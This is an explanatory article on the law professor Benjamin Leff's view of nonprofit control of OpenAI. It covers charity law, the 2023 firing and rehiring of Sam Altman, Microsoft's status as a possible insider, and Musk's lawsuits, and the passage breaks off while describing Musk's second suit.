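# Benjamin Leff on charity law and OpenAI's nonprofit control

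## Who is Benjamin Leff, and why does he want independent directors in charge of charities?

Benjamin M. Leff is a professor of tax and nonprofit law at American University in Washington, D.C. In *Musk's Lawsuit Ponders if Nonprofit Governance Can Protect a Social Mission* (2024), an article about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, he argued that the best available way to hold a business to a social mission is to have a charity control it and to give final authority to directors with no financial stake in the outcome. OpenAI had that structure when he wrote. Its board had recently dismissed and then rehired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, an early donor, had sued. Leff was not sure that either event exposed any obvious failing in the law.

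Leff earned his law degree at Yale in 2000 and clerked for a federal judge in Boston. He then spent six years at the firm Vinson & Elkins in Austin, where he worked on tax litigation, tax-exempt finance and tax-exempt organizations. After a visiting year at Harvard, he joined American University Washington College of Law in 2009 and became a full professor in 2015. His scholarship focuses on the regulation of nonprofits, according to his faculty biography, though he has also written a good deal on marijuana taxes and basic income. He has contributed to the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog since 2023.

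Leff's only known signed piece on OpenAI is the 2024 article in ProMarket, an online publication at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. His 2025 curriculum vitae lists no academic article or talk about the company, and his ProMarket author page shows nothing else. He wrote the article before Musk's case came to trial and before OpenAI restructured in 2025, so readers have to infer his view of either from his principles. The article states those principles more than it defends them. He defends them in academic work published between 2011 and 2018, mostly about charities and businesses far smaller than OpenAI.

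### What a charity is, and who polices it

A nonprofit in American law is an organization without owners. It may charge for what it does and earn a large surplus every year, but it may not pay that surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint. Malani and Posner (2007), in *The Case for For-Profit Charities*, explain that under this rule a founder may draw a salary, but it has to be fairly fixed and in line with what the manager of a comparable business earns. She cannot take the profits home as a bonus in good years.

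Here, a charity means a nonprofit that serves a public purpose, such as education or science, and qualifies for tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. It pays no income tax on its charitable work, and its donors may deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Malani and Posner think the deduction matters more than the exemption, since a company that reinvests its whole surplus has no real profit to tax either. In return for these benefits, the charity accepts the nondistribution constraint, and the law ties its assets to the charitable purpose in its founding documents.

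A charity has no shareholders who can vote its directors out, so the directors' legal duties are the main check on them. Peppiatt's *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board* lists these duties as loyalty, care and obedience. Loyalty means putting the charity's interests ahead of one's own. Care means being informed and reasonably diligent before deciding. Obedience means keeping the charity to its stated purpose, a duty with no close counterpart in business. The directors of a steel company may move it into software if they think that will be profitable, but the directors of a cancer charity may not simply turn it into an opera house.

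The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces the federal tax rules and can penalize insiders who enrich themselves at a charity's expense or withdraw the charity's tax exemption. Directors' duties come mostly from state law, and their main enforcer is the state attorney general, who can take a board to court. Fellow directors can usually sue too, but donors usually cannot because, as ProMarket's *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit* (2024) explains, a gift stops being the donor's property once the charity has it. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, three scholars of nonprofit law, doubt in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024) that the officials can do much in a case of OpenAI's size, given their depleted budgets.

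So it matters a great deal who the directors are. Leff describes almost all of nonprofit law as a system that leaves the most important decisions about the public interest to disinterested private people, with very little official review of what they decide. Yet federal law does not strictly require an independent board. The law firm Reinhart notes in *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the Independent Governing Board* that the IRS sees an independent board as a key protection against abuse and may look harder at a charity that lacks one, but a charity can qualify for exemption without it.

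### OpenAI's structure up to November 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI nonprofit). Under its certificate of incorporation, its purpose was to research, develop and distribute artificial intelligence technology that would benefit the public, and it would seek to release technology as open source "when applicable". Leff puts the donations it raised at $130 million. The board decided that gifts and grants would not be enough. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, according to Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026).

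Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz describe how the board kept control of that money. The OpenAI nonprofit owned and controlled OpenAI GP LLC, the general partner of OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership like OpenAI LP, the general partner manages the business and the other partners mainly supply capital. Employees and outside investors held stakes in OpenAI LP. They had agreed to a cap on their returns and signed a partnership agreement under which the nonprofit's board governed the business in line with the charitable purpose. OpenAI LP in turn held most of OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft held a minority share. OpenAI GP LLC also managed OpenAI LLC, so the charity's board had formal authority over every layer. In its operating agreement, OpenAI LLC advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

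Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. That was about 77 times the total that, by Leff's count, the OpenAI nonprofit had raised in gifts. A year later, press reports valued OpenAI LP at $80 billion to $90 billion. A small board oversaw the for-profit entities, and most of its members had no financial interest in them. Leff regards this arrangement as legally orthodox. He writes that a charity may raise capital from investors if it respects the limits on private gain and keeps control of the venture. Tax lawyers call the second condition the control test.

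### The agency theory

Putting people with nothing at stake in charge of a business of that size departs from the usual assumption in company law, which is that shareholders watch managers closely because their own money is at risk. Leff's reason for favoring this goes back to the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who argued in 1980 that nonprofits exist because of what he called contract failure. Some things are very hard to buy safely because the buyer cannot tell what she got. For example, someone who pays for clean water in a village on another continent normally never sees the village.

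Malani and Posner give the example of an entrepreneur who raises $10 million from donors to develop a water filter for African countries and does it for $8 million. If the law lets her keep the profit, she takes home $2 million, which may be a fair reward for working efficiently. But if she could save another $1 million by building a filter that clogs after a year, she would keep that too, and the donors would probably never find out. Under the nondistribution constraint, her salary is the same whichever filter she builds. This removes one strong motive for short-changing people who cannot check her work, although it does not make her competent or hard-working.

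Economists use the term agency costs for what people lose, and what they spend on supervision, when they depend on someone else to act for them. The donors in this example bear these costs. In *The Case Against For-Profit Charity* (2012), Leff adds that the government, which pays part of every deductible gift, bears them too.

To illustrate with figures that are not Leff's own, suppose a donor can deduct a $100 gift in full from income taxed at 37%. Her tax bill falls by $37, so the gift costs her $63 and the treasury $37. If the provider secretly pockets $20 of the $100, the donor loses $12.60 and the treasury $7.40. The donor chose the provider and may hear how the work is going, but the government pays its share of gifts to a vast number of organizations that it did not choose and cannot practically inspect one by one.

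The donor's interests can also differ from the government's. A donor might knowingly accept a provider that keeps $20 of every $100 because she admires its founder or hopes to do business with him. She bears only $12.60 of that $20. Taxpayers bear the other $7.40, though they never agreed to the arrangement and have no reason to tolerate it. Because the government is also paying, it needs protection that does not depend on the donor's vigilance, and a flat ban on distributing profits costs little to administer. Leff thinks this justifies reserving the charitable deduction for nonprofits.

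### The opposing case for for-profit charities

Leff's title reverses that of Malani and Posner, who had argued five years earlier that the government should offer the same tax breaks to any firm that does charitable work, whether or not it distributes profits. They object to what they call coupling, the practice of tying a tax benefit meant for charitable activity to one legal form, but not to the subsidy itself.

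Malani and Posner argue that the agency theory does not justify coupling. The theory explains why a cautious donor might prefer a nonprofit, but that donor can already choose one. It gives no reason to deny a deduction to another donor who has looked at a for-profit charity and is satisfied with it. They also reject the idea that donors need the rule to protect them from mistakes, because consumer protection law already deals with fraud. If profit-seeking firms swamped the IRS with doubtful claims to charitable status, they say, the IRS could charge applicants a fee.

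Malani and Posner also think coupling is wasteful. A talented founder who could earn a fortune at an ordinary start-up may never found the charity if she cannot share in its surplus, and staff may work less hard on flat pay. They cite an estimate by the former senator Bill Bradley and consultants from McKinsey that the nonprofit sector wastes $100 billion of value a year, and that better management and lower administrative costs could recover about $60 billion of it. They also point to Google, which had recently announced a philanthropic arm outside the nonprofit form and accepted the loss of the tax benefits.

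Leff's reply to the argument about donors is sound. The donor's choice cannot settle the matter, as Malani and Posner let it, when 37 cents of each dollar belong to the treasury. The argument about efficiency is harder to answer. If a share in the profits made charities much better at their work, the treasury might get more for its 37 cents even after the owners took their cut. But the evidence for that is weak. The $100 billion estimate concerns waste within nonprofits, and Malani and Posner link it to the missing profit motive only with an "if". Donors who claim no deduction offer a rough test. They lose no tax benefit by giving to a for-profit charity, so if such charities were much more efficient, they ought to have attracted these donors' money, but hardly any such charities have appeared.

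Leff thinks critics exaggerate the problem of pay. Summarizing his 2012 argument in *Preventing Private Inurement in Tranched Social Enterprises* (2015), he says that people often misunderstand how much compensation the law allows nonprofits to offer. He also concedes that some good causes need investors and entrepreneurs who expect to make money, and asks where in the structure the profit-making should go.

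His example is a project to replace charcoal stoves in Mozambique with cleaner ones that burn ethanol. Donors might pay for the stoves and investors for the ethanol supply, within a single business. A charity subsidizes the venture by putting in money on worse terms than the investors get, for instance by waiting until they have had their return. The "tranches" of the title are these layers of funding on different terms. The danger is that the subsidy may become extra profit for the investors instead of making stoves cheaper for the poor.

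Leff doubts that the IRS could reliably tell whether this had happened. It would have to know what return was fair to investors, which depends on how risky the venture looked at the outset, and nobody can measure that precisely. He would therefore have the IRS regulate who makes the decision and focus less on judging the result. Nobody in a position to control the charity should hold a profit-making stake in a venture that it subsidizes. That excludes the charity's founder, its directors, its major contributors and even its president's sister. The entrepreneur may profit as much as the market allows, so long as she has no such position in the charity. Leff is willing to trust the people who commit the charity's money to judge whether a bargain serves its mission, provided they cannot gain from a bad one.

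He goes further and calls an independent charity the best available overseer of a for-profit enterprise. He argues that even an investor who gets no tax break but cares about the mission does better to join a venture that includes such a charity, because she can rely on the charity's monitoring instead of paying for her own. The arrangement in the 2015 article resembles OpenAI's, though the stove charity is one funder among several and the OpenAI nonprofit controlled the whole business.

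### Who should sit on the board

Leff's curriculum vitae lists a series of talks he gave between 2010 and 2011 titled "Should the IRS Require Nonprofit Organizations to Have an Independent Board?" *Federal Regulation of Nonprofit Board Independence* (2011), the article that followed, proposes in its subtitle a focus on "independent stakeholders" as a "middle way". The term "independent stakeholders" suggests directors who care about what the charity does, as a donor or a patient might, without earning anything from it. Leff's OpenAI article uses a simpler, purely financial test, which counts decision makers as independent if they have no financial interest in the outcome. A director can pass that test and still know very little about artificial intelligence, or have firm and eccentric views on what would benefit humanity.

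Leff's later work helps to show what such independence can achieve. In *Some Implications of the Agency-Cost Theory of the Nonprofit Firm*, Leff (2018) treats the nondistribution constraint as a way for an enterprise to make a binding promise, and asks what could replace it in businesses that do pay out profits. He observes that different mechanisms suit different audiences, and that much depends on whether the commitment is negative or positive. A negative commitment is presumably a promise not to do something, such as pay out profits, and a positive one is a promise to achieve something, such as safe and widely useful technology. An accountant can check whether a charity has kept a negative commitment. Applied to OpenAI, the distinction implies that a board without financial interests gives good assurance against looting but much weaker assurance that the mission will succeed, since for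 that the public has to rely on the directors' judgment. This is an inference from Leff's work and not a claim he makes there.

It has to rely on the staff as well. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, tries to explain why nonprofit businesses do well in some industries without shareholders to monitor their managers, a question the agency theory leaves open. It argues that a shared purpose can substitute for monitoring, because it restrains managers and gives employees a common aim. If that is right, keeping a nonprofit enterprise to its purpose depends on what its employees want as well as on having directors without a stake. Many of OpenAI's employees held stakes in OpenAI LP, and by the autumn of 2023 they had a chance to sell them at a valuation of more than $80 billion.

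## Did Sam Altman's dismissal and return show that nonprofit control of OpenAI works?

On November 17, 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered to hire him and all of OpenAI's employees, according to Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group that wrote to California's attorney general about the affair. Almost all of the employees threatened to quit. They also stood to lose money, since the dismissal put their planned share sale at risk. By November 22, Altman was chief executive again. The directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, Bret Taylor became its chair, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat.

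Leff concluded that Altman's dismissal was the clearest evidence that OpenAI's structure was legally proper, but that its reversal raised doubts about whether the structure could protect the mission. These conclusions are compatible because the law he applies is mainly about who has the right to decide.

### Two rules against private gain

Charity law has separate rules for excessive benefits to insiders, called private inurement, and excessive benefits to anyone else, called private benefit. Tax law calls the insiders "disqualified persons." Leff thinks that people who confuse private inurement with private benefit cannot understand what nonprofit law does.

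The ban on inurement is in section 501(c)(3) itself and is absolute, so even a modest overpayment to an insider breaks it. The private benefit rule isn't in the statute. The Treasury derived it from the requirement that a charity operate exclusively for charitable purposes, so a benefit to an outsider breaks the rule only if it is substantial. Leff wrote in 2015 that no identifiable standard exists for measuring whether a benefit is substantial. The only penalty the IRS has for private benefit is revoking the charity's exemption.

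The law treats a charity's $1 million overpayment to its chief executive far more harshly than the same overpayment to its landlord, although the charity loses the same amount either way. Leff's explanation is that the landlord has to persuade directors who gain nothing from overpaying him, whereas the chief executive has influence over the people who set her pay. He cites the law professor John Colombo, who sees no reason why a charity would knowingly give away assets to someone with no influence over it. The argument is persuasive for landlords but less so for a partner that the charity depends on for billions of dollars.

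### What an insider pays

Before 1996, the IRS could punish inurement only by revoking the charity's exemption, which hurt the charity more than the person who had taken the money. Congress then added section 4958 to the tax code to tax the insider directly. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* gives the current rates.

If a charity pays an insider $5 million for work worth $3 million, the excess is $2 million. The insider must repay that excess and owes a first tax of 25% of it, or $500,000. If she does not repay any of it in time, she also owes a second tax of 200%, or $4 million, for a total of $4.5 million in tax. If she repays only $1.5 million, the second tax is 200% of the missing $500,000, or $1 million. The deadline is when the IRS assesses the first tax or sends a formal notice that she owes it, whichever comes first, but she can still avoid the second tax by repaying within a further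 90-day period.

Directors and managers who approve the payment face a separate tax of 10%. That would be $200,000 in this example, but Congress has capped the tax at $20,000 per transaction, for which those responsible are jointly liable. They owe it only if they knew that the payment was excessive and took part willfully and without reasonable cause. A director who opposed the payment does not owe the tax, and a director who relied on a professional's reasoned written opinion generally does not either. Because the penalty is so small, the law relies much more on directors having no reason to overpay insiders than on their fear of being caught.

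The taxes on insiders themselves can be very large. Leff cites *Caracci v. Commissioner*, in which the directors of a fairly small nursing charity faced taxes of $69,702,390 before an appeals court reversed the decision. The IRS can also still propose revoking a charity's tax-exempt status in appropriate cases.

Altman was an insider because he was chief executive and sat on the board. Leff therefore held that any return Altman received from the for-profit business could not exceed what an outsider would have received on similar terms. The independent directors had to judge first whether his return stayed within that limit. Leff thought it might be appropriate for the IRS or a state attorney general to look into whether it did, though he did not accuse Altman of taking too much.

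### The control test

Leff treats Microsoft as an outsider, so its profits raise only the question of private benefit. The IRS worked out how to handle partnerships between charities and for-profit companies in the 1990s, when nonprofit hospitals were combining with for-profit chains. In a whole-hospital joint venture, the charity moved its hospital into a company it co-owned with the chain. That company then did all the charity's charitable work, so the charity could keep its tax exemption only if the company still served a charitable purpose.

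Under Revenue Ruling 98-15, issued in 1998, the IRS presumes that a charity's venture with a for-profit partner serves the charity's purposes if the charity has enough control, and presumes the opposite if the partner has too much. Officials therefore don't have to judge every business decision. The Tax Court took the same approach in *Redlands Surgical Services* in 1999, and an appeals court affirmed two years later. In *St. David's Health Care System* (2003), another appeals court endorsed the control test but sent the case back because the parties still disputed whether the evidence showed that the charity had enough control.

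The IRS is less strict, and much less clear, about ventures that make up a small part of a charity's work. Leff argued in 2015 that a charity should not need formal control of these ventures, since an independent charity can protect its purpose in other ways, such as by contract. OpenAI could hardly have relied on that exception. Chan Loui (2024) notes in *OpenAI's structure raises questions about protecting its charitable mission* that the nonprofit reported assets of $19 million in 2022. Its for-profit operations were reportedly worth thousands of times as much, and it pursued its mission almost entirely through them. The hospital standard, which Leff applies, is therefore the natural one.

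Leff thinks OpenAI met that standard. Its lawyers had given the independent directors unambiguous control of the for-profit entities, and the dismissal proved that this control was legally real. Microsoft objected, but it had no vote and could not stop the board. Leff infers that an independent board can use its judgment to advance a public mission even when billions of dollars are at stake.

Other nonprofit lawyers read the dismissal similarly. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz note that the directors who removed Altman seemed worried that they could no longer supervise him. They argue that, if so, the directors were acting responsibly.

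Later testimony supports that account of their motives. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Toner said the board had no single cause for firing Altman but had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", Newsday reported. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence to show the directors that Altman had a "consistent pattern of lying", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings".

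Sutskever is an awkward case for a theory based on financial independence. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he put his current stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. It must have been worth much less in 2023, but he still had more to lose than directors with no stake, yet Toner described his approach to her as a starting point for the dismissal. Some people will act against their financial interest, but Leff claims only that the law should not count on it.

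### The reversal

Leff concedes that the board "almost immediately changed course", and he considers two explanations. The control test may give too much weight to formal facts, such as whether disinterested people sit on the board, and too little to who really has the power. Or the directors may have changed their minds about what was best for the organization. He does not choose between them. He still thinks the test was met, even if Altman "hand picked" the replacement directors, as Musk alleged, because a majority of the board would be financially independent.

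Public Citizen prefers the first explanation, arguing that the for-profit side won a fight it should legally have lost and that the directors lost their seats for trying to do their job. The trial produced some support for this when Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included removing the original board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. It is hard to say the directors merely changed their minds, because the terms included their own departure.

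On a more charitable reading, which Leff does not spell out, rehiring Altman may have been the best remaining way to serve the mission. By the time the board gave way, nearly all the staff were ready to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. If the directors had refused, they might have kept full legal control of a company with no employees. In that case, they still exercised independent judgment when they rehired him, but they chose among options that other people had set.

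The employees' threat to resign would have been just as effective against the board of an ordinary company, and charity law cannot stop people from resigning. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-profit LLCs* faults the directors for not anticipating the threat. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reports that experts blame poor governance more than the bad legal advice that some trial witnesses alleged. A better-prepared board might have explained itself to the staff early and lined up a successor they would accept. But the employees also had money at stake, so the directors came under pressure from people with a profit motive, even though the structure kept most of the directors from having one themselves. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz think the employees' protest letter would have meant more if they had not been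 hoping to profit.

Whether the episode counts as a success depends on what control means. Eldar and Orberg, who study businesses owned by nonprofits, define it as "exerting decisive influence" over a subsidiary's operations. OpenAI's board had the authority to do this, but its most important attempt lasted five days. The episode supports Leff's view of the law but gives little support to the idea that legal control is enough in practice. Leff himself wrote in 2015 that the ultimate question was how much independence can accomplish, and suggested that businesses with a social mission would be a good place to find out.

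### The stricter rule Leff proposed in 2015

In 2015, Leff proposed barring a charity's insiders from investing in any venture the charity subsidizes. His proposal is stricter than the law he describes in 2024, which allows an insider to earn a return from the business as long as the return is not excessive.

The 2024 statement describes existing law, while the 2015 argument is a proposal for how the IRS should apply it. At present, an insider who invests alongside her charity can argue that the charity's subsidy was all "used up" on the public good, so her return was no higher than the market rate. Because such claims are hard to check, Leff wanted the IRS to presume that any subsidy from the charity gives the other investors an excess benefit, which would keep insiders out of these investments. He thought the IRS could do this by issuing guidance, and that cautious charities should already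 behave as if it had.

Leff has not applied this proposal to OpenAI, but it would probably have affected the company. The nonprofit was to receive the profits left after investors reached their caps, which were 100 times their investment for the first round. The stove charity in his 2015 example is in a similar position. If the arrangement counted as a subsidy, directors such as Sutskever could not have held stakes in the business. Microsoft could have invested freely, as long as it was not an insider.

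In 2024, Leff does not mention the ban. He calls the present combination of strict rules on inurement and deference on private benefit "the right regulatory approach", which is consistent with his earlier work. He also writes that he is not sure the current regime has any obvious failing. That is harder to reconcile with his 2015 article, in which he found the rule on insiders' investments seriously unclear and wanted the IRS to tighten it.

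### Was Microsoft really an outsider?

Leff briefly argues that Microsoft was an outsider because it did not formally control the venture. He concludes that it was not a disqualified person and that its profits could not be inurement. But section 4958 does not require formal control. It covers anyone who was in a position to exercise "substantial influence" over the charity at any time in the five years before a transaction. The person need not have used that influence, according to the IRS's *Disqualified person*.

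The regulation, eCFR's *Definition of disqualified person*, automatically counts voting directors and chief executives as disqualified persons. For most others, it depends on facts such as whether the person founded the charity, is a major donor, or controls a substantial part of its budget. In May 2021, the Tax Court took a broad view of the definition in the case of a state senator named Fumo, who held no office in a charity that members of his staff ran but influenced its decisions and funding. TaxConnections' *Fumo v. Comm'r*, a law firm's summary, explains that the test is actual influence, not title. Even a donor who provides 2% of a charity's contributions may have leverage, presumably because he can threaten to stop giving.

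Microsoft could threaten much more than that. It was OpenAI's main investor, supplied much of its computing power, and offered jobs to the entire staff during the crisis. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, whom Public Citizen quotes, concluded that Microsoft could tell the board what to do without having a seat on it.

One example in the regulation looks even closer to OpenAI's situation. A charity puts its only hospital into a joint venture, and an outside company manages the hospital from day to day. The manager counts as an insider of the charity, even with no other connection to it. Leff discussed this example in 2015 and rejected the idea behind it as too broad, arguing that someone completely independent of a charity should not become an insider merely by controlling a business it helps to fund. This is his best available reply, but it is an argument about what the law should be.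 He also pointed out that the example covers only whole-hospital ventures, but that limit helps him little here because OpenAI was so similar to one.

A stronger reply, which is an inference and not Leff's own, is that Microsoft did not manage OpenAI. Altman did, and he was already an insider. Microsoft was also an investor, not a donor, and if bargaining power alone made a company an insider, a hospital's bank or largest supplier could become one too. Microsoft had also made its $10 billion investment months before the crisis, and the board could still dismiss Altman against Microsoft's wishes, which suggests that the company's influence was limited. Its part in his return is evidence of greater influence, which could count against it in any deal over the following five years. Even then, the IRS would have to show that Microsoft received more than it gave.

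Leff's conclusion is therefore probably right for Microsoft's early investments, but much less certain for any agreement Microsoft made with OpenAI after November 2023. The absence of formal control is not enough to decide the question in either case.

### Which interests make a director dependent?

Leff is confident in the new board because a majority of its directors are financially independent. Chan Loui questions how OpenAI decided who was independent. OpenAI considered only whether a director held equity in OpenAI, so a director could own a large part of a company that sold services to OpenAI and still count as independent. Musk's complaint alleged that Altman had significant interests in several such companies. If that is true, she writes, he did not need shares in OpenAI to benefit from its profits.

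Leff's test is wider than OpenAI's because it counts any financial interest in the outcome of a decision. Suppose a director owns a fifth of a chip company that hopes to sell OpenAI $100 million of equipment. She would pass OpenAI's test but fail Leff's once the board discussed the contract. Chan Loui's criticism therefore doesn't undermine Leff's principle, but it does weaken his claim about the replacement directors, because Leff gives no sign of having looked at their outside investments.

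Existing law offers some protection, although Leff does not make this argument in reply to her. If insiders own more than 35% of the voting power in a supplier, the supplier is a disqualified person, and section 4958 covers any overpayment to it. If the holding is smaller, the director can declare her interest and abstain. This works for a single contract but is much less useful when the board is deciding how quickly to release products or how much computing power to buy. A director with stakes in many of OpenAI's partners might gain from almost any decision to grow faster, and she could not abstain from all of those decisions and still do her job.

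Chan Loui also worries about the departure of the board's academic and policy experts, who were arguably the directors best able to judge whether OpenAI was developing its technology safely. Leff's financial test would not detect that loss of expertise, or a new director's reluctance to confront a chief executive who had helped choose her.

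## Is OpenAI's mission legally binding, and who can enforce it?

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court in February 2024. According to Good Morning America, he claimed that he and Altman had made a binding "founding agreement" in 2015 and that OpenAI's incorporation papers recorded it. He alleged that OpenAI had broken the agreement by working so closely with Microsoft and keeping its most advanced models secret. He sued for breach of contract, broken promises, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition.

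Leff expected courts to dismiss these state-law claims or reject them on the merits. But he thought they raised a serious question about whether nonprofit law lets founders make a credible promise to donors. The answer depends on what the founders wrote down and who can sue the directors.

### What the stated purpose requires

Musk apparently believed that releasing technology as open source, for anyone to use and modify, was essential to OpenAI's mission. Leff answers that the founding documents should then have contained an explicit restriction, because a broad purpose leaves the choice of means to the independent directors. Without a restriction, he writes, we can be certain only that Musk and the directors disagree about how best to pursue the mission, and the law is right to side with the directors.

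The purpose clause in OpenAI's 2015 founding documents says that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later heard Musk's federal case, quoted the clause in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, says this open-source commitment is loose and demands little.

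OpenAI amended its articles in April 2020, removing the open-source pledge and making its purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

A July 2019 deal is a good test of both wordings. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP and received an exclusive license to commercialize one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release the model as open source. Gonzalez Rogers describes the terms in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

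The 2015 wording probably allowed this. OpenAI had promised only to "seek" open release, and the directors could argue that a year's delay paid for research that would benefit the public. Their position would have been weaker if they had never considered releasing the model, or had kept it closed only to raise investors' returns. The license is even easier to defend under the 2020 wording, which does not mention open source. But that wording would fit poorly with a deal that permanently reserved AGI for one company's customers.

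If the founders had instead required OpenAI to publish every model as soon as it finished training, the Microsoft license would plainly have breached that rule. But the directors would also have had to publish a model that they thought could help someone build a biological weapon. The founders had agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", so they had a reason to keep some discretion over what to publish.

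Leff's advice to write the restriction down is sound but incomplete, because a board that can amend the charity's purpose can also delete the restriction. A founder who wanted the restriction to last would also have to limit the board's power to amend, which Leff's article does not discuss.

### Does the purpose forbid giving up control?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would give up control of the business. Legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed the plan in Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure AGI benefited everyone, and that building AGI was only its chosen method. They thought the nonprofit could not fulfill that purpose after handing the technology to a company whose directors had to consider shareholders'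 returns, so its control was too important for the nonprofit's directors to trade away.

The signatories relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a Delaware case about the duties of a charity's directors. Under the rule they quote, a charity has no legal power to act in a way that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its goals. Approval by disinterested directors does not change this, which limits the deference that Leff describes.

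OpenAI's purpose may not have been specific enough for this argument to succeed. The words the letter quotes do not mention control. The signatories rely instead on history, including OpenAI's 2019 announcement that the nonprofit's board would control the new business and Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that this control helped keep the company focused on its mission. This history is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought the purpose required, or at least of what they told the public.

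OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of principles, partly supports the opposite view. OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it. The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. If OpenAI can fulfill its purpose by helping another organization, that purpose can hardly require it to keep control of its own business in all circumstances.

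But somebody must have the authority to stop competing, and under the 2024 plan the nonprofit would have lost it. The directors would also have given up far more than in 2019, when they gave Microsoft a year's exclusive license for one model but remained free to decide differently about the next. Transferring control would have ended their power to make such decisions. The signatories are probably right that the directors needed a strong reason connected to the mission, and that investors' wish for a simpler structure was not one. They go too far if they mean that no reason could ever be good enough. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) similarly argues that OpenAI could abandon its nonprofit purposes only under specific conditions, which probably did not exist.

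### Who can enforce it?

Only the IRS can enforce federal tax law on charities, but it cannot order OpenAI to publish a model or keep a promise to Musk. Leff's suggestion that the IRS or a state attorney general might examine private inurement is therefore much narrower than Musk's complaint. An inquiry into insiders' financial returns would not determine whether OpenAI was pursuing its mission well.

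The tax rules seem to have influenced OpenAI's plans. In February 2022, Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure the company. According to the January 2026 order, one aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". But on Leff's account, giving up control should increase that risk, because control protects a charity in a joint venture. Perhaps OpenAI's advisers thought that a charity that only held an investment would face less risk than one that ran a business enriching its partners.

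State attorneys general have broader powers. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states can sue to protect its purpose and assets. Dana Brakman Reiser, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's leaders might have gone too far in commercializing its technology, and that a suit by an attorney general would be warranted if they had. She doubted that an attorney general would sue, because a suit would be expensive and could anger several technology billionaires. Both attorneys general intervened in 2025 and settled with OpenAI over its restructuring without a trial.

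A charity's own directors can also sue, but they may lose that right when they leave. California's law on self-dealing, which covers deals in which a director has a material financial interest, lets the attorney general sue. If the attorney general is joined in the case, the charity, a current member, director or officer, or a relator (a private person whom the attorney general authorizes to bring the case) may also sue. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and Shivon Zilis, a former director who joined his federal suit, left in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that neither could sue under this law, because past membership was not enough. They had asked California's attorney general for relator status and had received no answer.

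The same reasoning would presumably apply to Toner and McCauley, who left the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. They were two of the people who knew most about the dispute, and they had no financial stake in it, but they would have lost this route to court just when they might have wanted it. The people whom independent directors supervise can push them out, which is a real weakness of Leff's system.

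Donors have the weakest position because they usually cannot sue. Brakman Reiser writes that a gift's terms can give a donor the right to sue, but not over how the charity pursues its overall mission. Brakman Reiser therefore thought Musk was "surely the wrong person" to bring the case, whether or not he was right about OpenAI.

The limits on donors' ability to sue exist partly to protect charities from nuisance suits and competitors. Musk is a good example of the danger. He founded a rival AI company, xAI, in March 2023. In February 2025, while he was asking a court to stop OpenAI from transferring its assets, he and other buyers offered $97.4 billion for all of those assets.

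Brakman Reiser and Leff agree that Musk should not decide what OpenAI's mission requires. Leff is content to leave the question to disinterested directors, but Brakman Reiser worries that nobody may act if the directors fail too, and she calls for "creative solutions". The attorneys general's intervention in 2025 partly addresses her worry, though they intervened only when OpenAI proposed a restructuring. Neither had sued over the commercial decisions that concerned her in 2024.

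### Musk's second lawsuit

Musk dropped the state suit and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the number of alleged offenses had risen from four to 14. By November it had reached 26. The most important new claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and intends to bind the recipient to it. For example, a $1 million gift to a hospital for medical research creates a charitable trust, but an unrestricted gift does not.

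This gave Musk a way around Leff's objection. He no longer needed an open-source rule in OpenAI's founding documents if he could show that he had attached one to his own donations. He said he had given about $38 million on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source.

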